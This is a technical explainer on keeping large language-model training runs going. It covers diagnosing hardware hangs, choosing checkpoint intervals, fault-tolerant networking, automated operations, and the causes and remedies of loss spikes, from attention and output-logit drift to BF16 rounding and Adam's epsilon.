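Hangs are hard to diagnose. If one GPU never joins an exchange of gradients, all the others wait for it, and the first to report a timeout may be a healthy one. The default timeout is 30 or 60 minutes. Operators can notice a hang sooner by watching for a drop in network traffic, but the drop doesn't show which machine caused the hang.

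ByteDance deliberately removes more machines than necessary. Its system records which function every process is executing and groups the processes that match. It treats the largest groups as healthy, finds the parallel group that the remaining processes share, and removes all of that group's machines. In one case it removed six machines and training resumed on spares. Stress tests lasting several days then found that two of the six had defective processors. The other four were healthy and went unused during the tests, but this wasted far less computing time than stopping thousands of GPUs for those days.

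Meta built a tool that traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it reaches one that isn't waiting for another. Its engineers tested the tool by causing about 1,500 hangs, and it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of them. The tests used jobs with hundreds of GPUs, though, so they don't show how accurate the tool is on tens of thousands.

Wang's system, SCOUT, relies on the copies of the model that data parallelism creates. Llama 3's main layout had 128 copies, so every GPU had 127 counterparts that held the same part of the model and should have been at the same point in the same step. A small program on each server's CPU, separate from the training program, tracks each GPU's progress and which exchange it is about to join. If the job hangs, these programs compare their records, and a GPU that differs from a strict majority of its counterparts is the suspect.

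The comparison needs at least three copies, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which one is faulty. It also assumes that most of the copies are healthy. If all the counterparts stopped at the same point, the comparison doesn't identify the source of the failure, and the operators still have to test the hardware and the network.

Lao and colleagues see the restart, rather than diagnosis, as the bottleneck. They assume in their comparison that software finds the fault instantly, and the restart alone still wastes a large share of the cluster's time at the biggest scales. Both views can be right because they apply to different faults. A restart of six and a half minutes can easily take longer than diagnosis when a GPU reports its own failure, but a half-hour search for the cause of a hang takes far longer than the restart. Hangs made up 10 percent of the incidents at ByteDance.

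### How often to save

A short calculation gives the best interval between checkpoints. Suppose that each save halts training for c seconds, that the run saves every t seconds, and that failures come every M seconds on average. Saving takes up a fraction c/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys t/2 seconds of work on average, which adds a fraction t/(2M):

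fraction of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), is zero:

best interval t = √(2cM)

smallest loss = √(2c/M)

The formula is named after Young and Daly and is decades older than language models. For Llama 3, M is 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that saving a checkpoint took about 2.5 seconds, by dividing the checkpoint's size by the speed of Meta's storage. The best interval would then be about 4 minutes, and the run would lose about 2 percent of its time. If a save took 60 seconds, the best interval would be 19 minutes and the loss about 10 percent. The loss is only about five times as large for a save 24 times as long because it grows with the square root of the save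 time.

The interval doesn't have to be exact, because saving half or twice as often as the formula recommends raises the loss by only a quarter, from about 2.1 to 2.7 percent in the first example. Shortening the halt is more useful. Shanghai AI Laboratory made it between 3.6 and 58.7 times shorter by copying the checkpoint into the server's main memory, then writing it to storage in the background while training continued.

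Restarts that take r seconds each use a further fraction r/M of the time, whatever the interval between saves. At Llama 3's failure rate, 30-minute restarts would take another 16 percent of the time. Meta had more than 90 percent effective training time, so its restarts can't normally have taken that long. The restart of six and a half minutes that Lao and colleagues describe would take about 3.5 percent, which is more than saving and repeated work take together when each save lasts 2.5 seconds.

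Kokolis and colleagues applied a fuller version of the formula to a run on about 12,000 GPUs in their less reliable cluster. With five-minute restarts, reaching 90 percent effective training time would require shortening each save to around 10 seconds or cutting the failure rate from 6.5 per thousand node-days to about 1.

The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment, which may not be true. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, simulates failures using a distribution in which the risk is highest just after a failure and then declines. When failures cluster this way, an engineer might reasonably save more often just after a restart. The formula also becomes inaccurate if failures come almost as often as saves.

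### Do failures limit the size of a run?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures don't stop training clusters from growing. It assumes that each GPU will keep failing about once every 50,000 hours and estimates how large a cluster could get before failures came as fast as the run could save a checkpoint. With Llama 3's save time of 2.5 seconds, the limit would be about 70 million GPUs. If every GPU instead copied its 4 gigabytes of checkpoint data to four others over the network, a save would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to about 560 million.

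Both estimates keep the model at the size of Llama 3. A cluster that large would train a larger model, so Epoch AI also lets the number of parameters grow with the square root of the number of GPUs. This follows from the Chinchilla scaling rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. If the network's total capacity grows with the cluster too, the limit rises to between 94 billion and 9 sextillion GPUs, depending on how fast the capacity grows, so there is no limit in practice. The need for spares doesn't change this result much. For a million GPUs, Epoch AI estimates that 480 spare nodes, about 0.4 percent of the cluster, would be enough even if each replacement took a day to arrive.

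Epoch AI's formula for lost time leaves out restarts, although the same analysis estimates that reading a Llama 3 checkpoint back from storage would take about 5 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, restarts would take up 2.7 percent of the time, more than the 2.1 percent in the headline estimate. The omission matters far more on a larger cluster. A million GPUs would have a failure every 3 minutes, and if every failure stopped the whole job for 5 minutes, it would make almost no progress.

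At Meta, setting up communication took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. At the larger scale, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time.

The engineers solved this by restarting only part of the job. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. Once repaired, the group fetches the current state from the others and rejoins. The engineers estimate that each failure then stops the whole job for only about 3 minutes and slows it to 11/12 of full speed for another 7, which raises the effective training time to 80 percent. (Their printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68 percent.) In tests with small models on 256 GPUs,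 removing and re-adding groups made no clear difference to the finished model.

Both percentages are uncertain. In the full-scale test, the stalls for one failure added up to nearly 5 minutes. The 3-minute figure apparently includes two fixes that the engineers had not yet retested at that scale. With the measured stalls, the result would be about 72 percent. The 44 percent figure may be too low. If failures came every 50 minutes, as the rate from the 32,000-GPU job implies, full restarts would give about 80 percent.

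Epoch AI's conclusion holds up as a statement about what is possible. The failure data don't imply a maximum cluster size, provided that a failure stops only a small part of the job or stops the whole job very briefly. Meeting that condition requires new engineering with each increase in scale, as Epoch AI also says. It noted that only Google had demonstrated in-memory checkpoints for training at this level, but ByteDance's system now uses them too.

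### Networks that survive a broken link

Another approach is to prevent a fault from stopping the job. Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a network protocol that OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers published in May 2026, does this for many network faults. Before MRC, a broken link between a GPU's network card and the nearest switch would end the training job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

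With MRC, each network card splits its connection into four or eight slower ones, each to a separate parallel network. The card spreads the packets of every transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet carries the memory address where it belongs, so the packets can arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path within microseconds and resends the packet on another. It then sends test packets along the abandoned path and starts using it again once enough get through.

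*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes network failures that occurred while OpenAI was training its models. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component repeatedly cut four links, three of them to nodes in the job. The run slowed by about 25 percent for a minute, then returned to full speed. During another run, on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to restart four of the switches in the network's upper tier. In the case the paper shows in detail, the run slowed briefly when the switch stopped forwarding packets, and the restart itself had no effect. Links between switches failed several times a minute without noticeably slowing training.

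The job still stops if the optical component on the network card itself fails, because all of the card's connections go down together. Araujo and colleagues say this is rare. They had no large cluster on which to compare MRC directly with an older protocol, so they ran those tests on small ones. The design also depends on the layout of the network. Ding, Pradeep and Singh (2026), in *OMRC*, found that failures still slow MRC down in data centres that connect accelerators directly by optical links, and propose an extension that reroutes the traffic.

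A perfect network would have prevented only about one in ten of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. Switches, cables and network cards caused 42 of the 419, and the rest included failures of the GPUs and their memory.

### What operators no longer do by hand

In the spring of 2023, engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory took turns being on call day and night to restart training by hand, because their framework couldn't recover automatically. An early 104-billion-parameter model lost a lot of progress to rollbacks. They later built a system that filters the logs of a failed job and compares the errors with rules from past failures. If no rule matches, a language model (GPT-4 at the time) reads the remaining lines, identifies the likely cause and writes a new rule. The engineers estimate, without a rigorous measurement, that the system reduced manual work by about 90 percent.

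If the cause looks like hardware, the system finds the bad node by automating a test that an operator could run by hand. It pairs up all the nodes and makes each pair exchange data. If a pair fails, either node could be at fault, so the system pairs each of them with a node that passed. The bad node is the one that fails again.

Software has also replaced some personal judgement about which nodes to avoid. Researchers on Meta's research clusters used to keep their own lists, but Kokolis and colleagues found that these did not correlate strongly with which nodes failed. They built a detector that uses signals such as repair tickets, error codes and past job failures, and it identified 40 bad nodes, less than 2 percent of each cluster. With those nodes gone, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 to 4 percent. Failures can also be concentrated on a small cluster. In *From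 Detection to Recovery* (2026), three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

At ByteDance, simple automatic responses handle most incidents. Across 19 large jobs, the system resolved about 33 percent of failures by removing a machine that a routine check had flagged, 23 percent by retrying, and 9 percent by undoing a recent code change. The designers included the last response because they expected engineers to introduce bugs during a months-long run. OpenAI's network also needs less attention than it used to. Operators previously took a faulty link out of service and coordinated the repair with the teams running training jobs. Now technicians repair links while they are in use, and operators restart a malfunctioning upper-tier switch without telling the training teams.

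Operating experience shaped much of this software. ByteDance's system, for example, waits for a second network alert within five minutes before it removes a machine, because many network faults clear on their own. Its designers chose that threshold from experience, and another cluster might need a different one. People still investigate many faults that produce wrong numbers instead of error messages. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, finding the cause of one such fault could take several hours to several days.

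## Why does the loss spike or diverge?

A run can fail even when every GPU is working properly. The loss may jump and recover within a few steps, or it may start rising late in the run and never come back down. OPT-175B diverged repeatedly, and its engineers could see which other metrics went wrong along with the loss, but not what caused the divergence. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, but most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones whose failures they are trying to explain.

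### Attention that fixes on a single token

In an attention layer, each token collects information from the tokens before it. The layer computes a query vector q for the token and a key vector k for each token it can draw on, and compares them:

attention logit = q · k / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 1 and 2 give weights of 27 and 73 percent. If the queries and keys grew until the logits were 10 and 20, the second token would get more than 99.99 percent. The layer would then copy almost entirely from that token. It would also get almost no gradient to correct this, because small changes to the logits would barely affect the weights.

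Google researchers had this problem with a 22-billion-parameter image model. Their fix, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard size before the comparison, so the logits can't keep growing just because the vectors do.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models by training them at very high learning rates. Without QK-norm, the highest learning rate that worked fell as the models grew. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with QK-norm at a rate of 0.3, several thousand times the peak rate for Llama 3 405B.

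They also predicted a failure. Every run whose largest attention logit passed about 10,000 had diverged, so they fitted a curve of that logit against model size and extended it. The curve implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. To check that large logits alone do harm, they forced them on a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with all its attention and feed-forward layers removed.

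It is less clear why the logits grow. Wortsman and colleagues found that the queries and keys were getting longer, not more closely aligned. They suspect the dot product makes this worse, since doubling the length of both vectors quadruples the logit. The logits also grew in a version of attention without a softmax, so the softmax isn't the cause.

### Output logits that drift

The final layer of the model has a similar weakness. It holds one vector eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplies it by the model's final internal state h to get that token's output logit, zᵢ = eᵢ · h. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which give the loss for the correct token t:

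pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … over the whole vocabulary

loss = −ln pₜ = ln Z − zₜ

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum Z by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. The loss therefore depends only on the differences between logits and doesn't keep the logits themselves near zero.

Under plain gradient descent they would tend to stay there. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the yᵢ each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero. The gradient for the vector eᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, which also sums to zero over the vocabulary. Each step therefore moves some token vectors one way and others the opposite way, and their average doesn't change.

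Adam breaks this balance because it rescales each gradient separately. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the first token is correct, and the logits are the parameters. The gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Plain gradient descent raises the first logit by as much as it lowers the other two combined, so the average stays the same. But if those gradients have been steady, Adam moves each logit by about the learning rate α. The first logit rises and the other two fall, so the average drops by about α/3.

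A real vocabulary has many thousands of rare tokens, and Adam scales up their small gradients. These gradients vary from batch to batch, so the drift is slower than in this example, but it adds up over a long run and is faster at higher learning rates. In one of Wortsman and colleagues' small models, the output logits became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged.

Google's engineers encountered this instability while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and introduced a penalty called z-loss. It adds λ(ln Z)² to the loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but raises ln Z by c, so the penalty constrains this shift. The penalty is 0.01 at ln Z = 10 but 1.0 at ln Z = 100, which is comparable to the whole loss of a well-trained model. Its gradient for logit zᵢ is 2λ(ln Z)pᵢ. These gradients sum to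 2λ ln Z, whereas those of the ordinary loss sum to zero, so the penalty can reverse a drift in the average logit.

That push is proportional to pᵢ, so it falls mainly on tokens with high probability. A single logit can become extremely negative without affecting Z, and z-loss won't pull it back. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) proposes a more direct remedy called μ-centering, which subtracts the average μ of all the token vectors from each one after every step. This makes the average logit, μ · h, zero. The probabilities don't change because every logit shifts by the same amount.

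Stollenwerk and colleagues compared the remedies on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the rates. For the largest model, this average was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping, which squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30, and 0.06 with μ-centering. They treat soft-capping and μ-centering as equally good because divergence is partly random.

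### How rounding makes the drift harmful

In exact arithmetic, a shared shift has no effect on the probabilities or the gradients, so removing it with μ-centering should make no difference. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Columbia University and elsewhere, October 2026) proposes that μ-centering helps because the output layer usually runs in BF16, where the shift is no longer harmless.

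BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger numbers. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, the gap is 2ᵉ⁻⁷. It is about 0.001 near 0.2 and 0.5 between 64 and 128.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 0.0 and 0.2, which gives them probabilities of 45 and 55 percent. Adding 100 to both logits doesn't change these probabilities in exact arithmetic. But BF16 has no value between 100.0 and 100.5, so 100.2 rounds to 100.0 and the two tokens become equally likely. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before computing the exponentials, but this can't restore a difference already lost to rounding.

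The errors get worse as the drift continues. From 1,024 to 2,048 the gap is 8, so logits of 1,024 and 1,027 also become equal, and their probabilities are equal when they should be 5 and 95 percent. The quantity to watch is therefore the average logit relative to the spread of the logits, because the average determines the rounding error and the spread determines the probabilities.

### Time-bomb spikes

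The Columbia team tested the explanation on models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained with QK-norm to rule out runaway attention logits. It focused on what it calls time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently.

In one set of experiments, the team trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that size. Runs at different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then, in some of the runs with higher rates, the loss stopped falling and rose steadily until the end. Shorter runs with a 28-million-parameter model ended before the problem became visible.

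The most informative experiment changed only the precision of the output layer. The team trained the 28-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens with three settings for that layer. In FP32, the output layer did everything in 32 bits. In mixed BF16, the usual choice for large runs, it multiplied in BF16 but kept its weights in FP32. In pure BF16, it also stored the weights and Adam's averages in BF16. The table shows how many runs out of five developed a time-bomb spike at each peak learning rate.

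| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed BF16 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pure BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

(A dash means the paper gives no result.) At a rate of 0.1, the pure BF16 runs also failed earlier than the mixed ones. The output logits grew in the FP32 runs too, but those runs stayed stable, so growth alone wasn't enough to cause a failure. The team recomputed the BF16 logits in FP32 from the same internal states and found that the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

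This is strong causal evidence, because the precision of one layer made the difference between five failures and none. However, standard softmax code can also round the correct token's gradient to zero when the model is very confident. When the team replaced that code with a corrected version, none of the five mixed BF16 runs failed, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. In pure BF16, the correction only delayed the failures. More than one kind of rounding error may therefore contribute to the failures.

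Running the output layer in FP32 is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of compute because that layer performs one of the largest multiplications in the model. The team proposes training the output layer with SGD with momentum and everything else with AdamW. SGD with momentum adds up past gradients, giving older ones less weight, and multiplies the total by a single learning rate. If each step's gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so does the total, and the average token vector doesn't drift.

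The change needs tuning because the vectors for rare tokens move slowly without Adam's rescaling. To compensate, the team raised momentum from the usual 0.9 to 0.99, which lets a steady gradient build up to 100 times its size instead of 10, and chose a separate learning rate for the layer.

In the time-bomb experiments with the 28-million-parameter model, z-loss, μ-centering and SGD with momentum all prevented failure and kept the rounding error small. In another setup, designed to produce fast spikes, a 404-million-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3 finished with a loss of 3.17 when SGD was used on the output layer. The runs with plain AdamW, z-loss and μ-centering all spiked without recovering and finished with losses between 6 and 29. At a learning rate of 0.1, though, z-loss and μ-centering did slightly better than SGD. SGD's advantage was therefore that it tolerated extreme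 learning rates, which matters less to a team that can choose a lower one. In pure BF16, the model also learned more slowly with SGD than with the other remedies.

At 1.4 billion parameters, SGD on the output layer gave a lower final training loss than AdamW, z-loss or μ-centering, but the team ran each method only once. For now, z-loss has the longer track record, and Marin, an open training project, still includes it in the recipe for a 535-billion-parameter run.

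### When Adam remembers the wrong gradients

Fast spikes may come instead from v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when αh, the learning rate times the curvature of the loss, exceeds 2. Adam divides α by √v, so its stability depends on αh/√v. Momentum raises the limit to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 38 when β₁ = 0.9.

As a model improves, its gradients shrink, v shrinks with them, and αh/√v rises towards the limit. Once αh/√v passes the limit, the gradients start to grow. This growth should increase v and bring αh/√v back below the limit, but v responds slowly because it mostly reflects old gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, each new squared gradient adds only a thousandth of its value to v.

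*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect on the loss ½w², whose curvature never changes. With β₂ = 0.99, training crossed the stability limit at step 782, but v kept shrinking until step 845. Over those 63 steps, √v fell by roughly a quarter while the gradient grew, so the updates, already too large, became larger still. The loss spiked, the large gradients raised v, and training recovered. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v kept up with the gradient, and the loss only oscillated mildly.

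They then looked for the same sequence of events in language models. A model with about 10 million parameters spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in some layers decayed by a factor of 0.999 per step, as it does when new gradients contribute almost nothing. The curvature in the direction of the gradient stayed above the limit for several steps at all seven spikes and at no other time. A 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed the same pattern at the spike they examined, and lower values of β₂ made spikes rarer.

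*COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi et al., 2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, attributes spikes at those changes to the same lag. A new batch size alters the typical size of the gradients, but v still reflects gradients from the old batch size.

A lower β₂ is easy to try, and many large runs already use 0.95, but it doesn't rule out spikes. The K2-Horizon models and a 546-billion-parameter Meta model all used that value and still had them. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta model, the largest of the four it covers.

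Its explanation depends on ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, which is usually 10⁻⁸. If a parameter's gradient is steady at 10⁻¹⁰, ε is much larger than √v, so the parameter moves by only about 1 percent of the learning rate. Molybog and colleagues describe what can follow:

1. The early layers learn useful features, and their gradients fall below ε. Those layers almost stop changing.
2. Because the layers are nearly frozen and the batches are very large, their gradients hardly vary from one step to the next. Without ε, Adam would move every parameter in these layers by nearly a full learning rate.
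3. The later layers keep changing. Eventually a batch arrives for which the frozen features no longer work, and the early gradients jump above ε.
4. All the parameters in those layers take nearly full steps at once. The direction depends on the sign of each gradient and not on its size, so it has little to do with the steepest way down. The loss rises, the next gradients are larger still, and a chain reaction follows.

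The loss spiked often in the 546-billion-parameter model, moderately often in the 65-billion one, and never in the 30-billion and 7-billion ones. In healthy layers, the values of Adam's updates formed a bell curve. In some layers of the unstable models, they formed two humps, one of positive updates and one of negative, as the theory predicts. The researchers found no such layers in the two stable models. In the largest model, the gradients in the early layers grew one step before the loss did.

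Google's engineers got past loss spikes in PaLM by skipping the batches around them, yet the same batches caused no spikes when the engineers later trained the model on them. This fits Molybog and colleagues' theory, in which a batch starts a chain reaction only if it arrives while the optimizer is in the vulnerable state.

The theory doesn't explain why the loss recovers after some spikes and not others. Molybog and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model with another optimizer, which they say would be needed to confirm that Adam is responsible. But Wortsman and colleagues independently found that gradients shrink towards ε as models and learning rates grow. For a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. An engineer can change ε in one line of code, but may not suspect it because it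 seems only to prevent division by zero.

### Embeddings that start too small

Another explanation begins before the first training step. Each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) has two sub-layers, one for attention and one feed-forward network. A sub-layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + f(norm(x))

The residual connection carries x forward unchanged. The normalization divides x by its standard deviation σ, so in the backward pass it multiplies gradients by 1/σ. If x is very small, the gradients that pass through f become very large.

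Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, calculated how much a gradient can grow on its way through a feed-forward sub-layer. The factor is at most

1 + C σ₁σ₂ / σ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the sub-layer's two weight matrices and C depends on their dimensions. The factors multiply, so a limit of 1.05 at each of 100 sub-layers would still allow 130-fold growth. Keeping the product small requires small weights in the sub-layers and a large enough x.

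Common software meets the first condition but not the second. It initializes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the network, with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), where d is the width of the model. At a width of 4,096, this is about 0.01, so the first normalization multiplies gradients by about 100. Wider models start with even smaller embeddings, which may be one reason larger models are less stable. The original 2017 transformer multiplied its embeddings by √d, which brings the standard deviation to 0.63 at any width, but later implementations left this step out.

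Takase and colleagues restored this multiplication. With 1.7 billion parameters, it prevented the loss spikes seen in the standard setup. Normalizing the embeddings worked equally well, as BigScience had already found by experiment. With 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and training had to stop, but the rescaled model trained normally. At 0.0001, both models were stable and performed about equally well. The rescaled model performed better at the higher rate than either model did at the lower one.

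The calculation describes the network at the start of training and gives only an upper limit. It is less informative about spikes that come much later. In *K2-Horizon*, nearly half of the spikes in the 32-billion-parameter model came after the first 40 percent of training. Takase and colleagues don't present their conditions as a complete cure and recommend adding other safeguards, such as z-loss.

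### Data, optimizer state or curvature

The spikes in these experiments look alike on a loss curve, and researchers disagree about what starts them. Bad data is the most obvious possible cause, because a spike begins on a particular batch. The Columbia team traced one fast spike in a 162-million-parameter model to individual predictions. In the worst of them, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "Command". It gave an unrelated word ending an output logit of 782, and its loss on the correct ending was 610, compared with about 11 for random guessing. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and changed nothing else, the loss fell to 12.7.

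Ignoring the worst 0.2 percent of tokens removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches only postponed the spikes, even when the team also restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. Giving the network's normalization layers adjustable scales was a small change, but it removed the fast spikes in all five pairs of runs the team compared.

PaLM's engineers had more success with skipping batches, but they also restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike, so the model was in a different state when it reached the later data. Neither experience suggests that cleaner data alone would solve the problem.

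Deciding whether the optimizer or the curvature is the cause is harder. According to earlier research summarized by Wortsman and colleagues, training tends to move a network into regions where the loss is more sharply curved, until the learning rate is too high for them. The loss then spikes, and the parameters move to a flatter region. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares this to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley.

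Bai and colleagues reply that Adam spikes even on ½w², where the curvature is constant, so spikes don't require rising curvature. They accept that both processes probably operate in large models and that nobody has cleanly separated them. The ratio αh/√v can cross the limit either because the curvature h rises or because √v falls. To tell which happened, researchers have to measure the curvature during training, which Bai and colleagues found required too much computation for models much above 200 million parameters. Farid lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

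### Do small models fail for the same reasons?

The case for studying instability in small models rests mainly on the work of Wortsman and colleagues. They studied two instabilities first seen in large models, one in the attention logits and one in the output logits, and found that the same remedies worked in small models. The learning rate at which training failed also fell as models grew, so a very high rate in a small model may stand in for an ordinary rate in a large one. Their correct forecast for the 4.8-billion-parameter model supports this, although that model is about 80 times smaller than Llama 3 405B. They limited their claims to slow divergence and did not try to reproduce fast spikes.

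Molybog and colleagues, however, warn that a spike in a small model may have a different cause from one in a large model, and may need a different remedy. Meta's experience gives this some support, since its 7- and 30-billion-parameter runs had no spikes to study.

The time-bomb experiments used very different settings from a normal large run. Every mixed BF16 model failed at a learning rate of 0.1, but none did at 0.01, which is still over 100 times the peak rate for Llama 3 405B. Weight decay delays these failures, and the team used none. Smaller batches bring the failures on sooner, and the team's batches held about 131,000 tokens, compared with 16 million for Meta's. The 28-million-parameter model also saw about 570 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3 405B. Rounding affects large logits the same way at any scale, but these experiments can't establish how often logits in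 a frontier run drift far enough for it to matter. The team says its findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

A conclusive test would repeat a large, unstable run with one suspected cause removed. The comparison by Takase and colleagues at 13 billion parameters comes closest, because it used an ordinary learning rate and changed only the scale of the embeddings. Running the same test at 400 billion parameters would require paying for a second frontier run.

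## What do engineers do when a run becomes unstable?

When the loss jumps, engineers usually have to respond before they know whether the cause is the data, the optimizer, rounding or the network design. They have six main options, listed roughly in increasing order of the resources they require.

| Response | Cost | Assumption about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing, if the loss recovers | The damage is small and further training will repair it |
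| Restart from the latest checkpoint | The steps since that checkpoint | The spike was partly chance, and the checkpoint is healthy |
| Roll back further | Hundreds or thousands of steps | The model or optimizer was already in a bad state at the latest checkpoint |
| Skip data | A rollback, plus some unused text | Those batches are harmful, at least to the model in its current state |
| Lower the learning rate | Slower learning from then on | The optimizer's steps are too large |
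| Change the architecture or recipe | Possibly the whole run | The design itself produces the instability |

A cheap response becomes expensive if its assumption is wrong, because thousands of GPUs keep running while the engineers find out.

### Waiting and restarting

Waiting out a loss spike is often reasonable because gradient clipping limits the damage. In the 65-billion-parameter run that *LLM360 K2* describes, spikes usually came with large gradient norms, so clipping kept the affected batches from changing the model much. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, and on some of those steps the gradient norm was too small for clipping to take effect. Evaluations showed that the long spikes harmed the model, and the team rolled back after two of them.

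*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, also distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores down to nearly the level of random guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, says that engineers also let training continue through a narrow spike and rolled back after a cluster of wide ones. This rule is hard to apply early because a wide spike looks like a narrow one for its first few steps.

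Restarting from the latest checkpoint repeats the same steps on the same data, so the spike would return if every calculation came out exactly as before. A restart can only help if something changes. For example, a temporary hardware fault may have cleared, or the GPUs may add numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences.

*EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on loss spikes in mixture-of-experts models, tested whether altering a single optimizer update could prevent a spike. The researchers picked two points where the loss rose sharply and ran seven variations of each. Every variation changed one update, for instance by freezing suspect weights for that step, and then continued training normally. None of them prevented the rise, though two hand-picked events can't establish a general rule.

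### Rolling back and skipping data

Google's engineers combined two of the responses when they trained PaLM in 2022. The loss spiked about 20 times, and each time they restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data around it. Training then continued past the spike.

The skipped batches caused no spikes when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint, so a spike apparently required both a particular batch and a particular model state. The PaLM procedure is robust because it changes both, but this also means engineers can't tell from its success which change mattered.

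The Ling team automated a response based on the same idea. When its software detects a spike, it skips the update and randomly mixes the data into later batches. If the spike persists, the software also lowers the learning rate for the affected step. Returning the data makes sense only if the same text is harmless at another point in training. The team reports a smoother loss curve after introducing the procedure, but this doesn't separate the effect of skipping updates from that of lowering the learning rate.

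Sometimes the data is at fault. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, including sequences that repeated a single token throughout. It also attributes 16 regular dips in the loss during each phase of training to duplicate documents, which sat at about the same position in each of the phase's 16 files. The team checked that the dips had no measurable effect on training. Both causes were visible in the text, but an engineer who simply rolled back and lowered the learning rate could have missed them.

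### How the K2-Horizon team detects spikes

The K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026, come with an unusually full record of what went wrong. To compare spikes across all six models, the team calculated how far each step's loss stood above its recent level:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here y is the loss at that step and m is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1 percent of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in the window and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. A few extreme losses hardly move a median, so a short spike has little effect on the baseline it is measured against.

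A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a z of about 15, and training continued unaffected. A third of that jump, to a loss of about 0.95, would have been enough to count as a spike.

The monitor that acted on spikes during the run used a simpler test. Every 30 minutes, it checked the last 35 minutes of losses for 10 consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it stopped the run and relaunched it from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps. A looser test, which required 5 consecutive steps above 0.95 and at least one above 0.99, only notified the engineers. The single-step jump to 1.07 would have triggered neither test.

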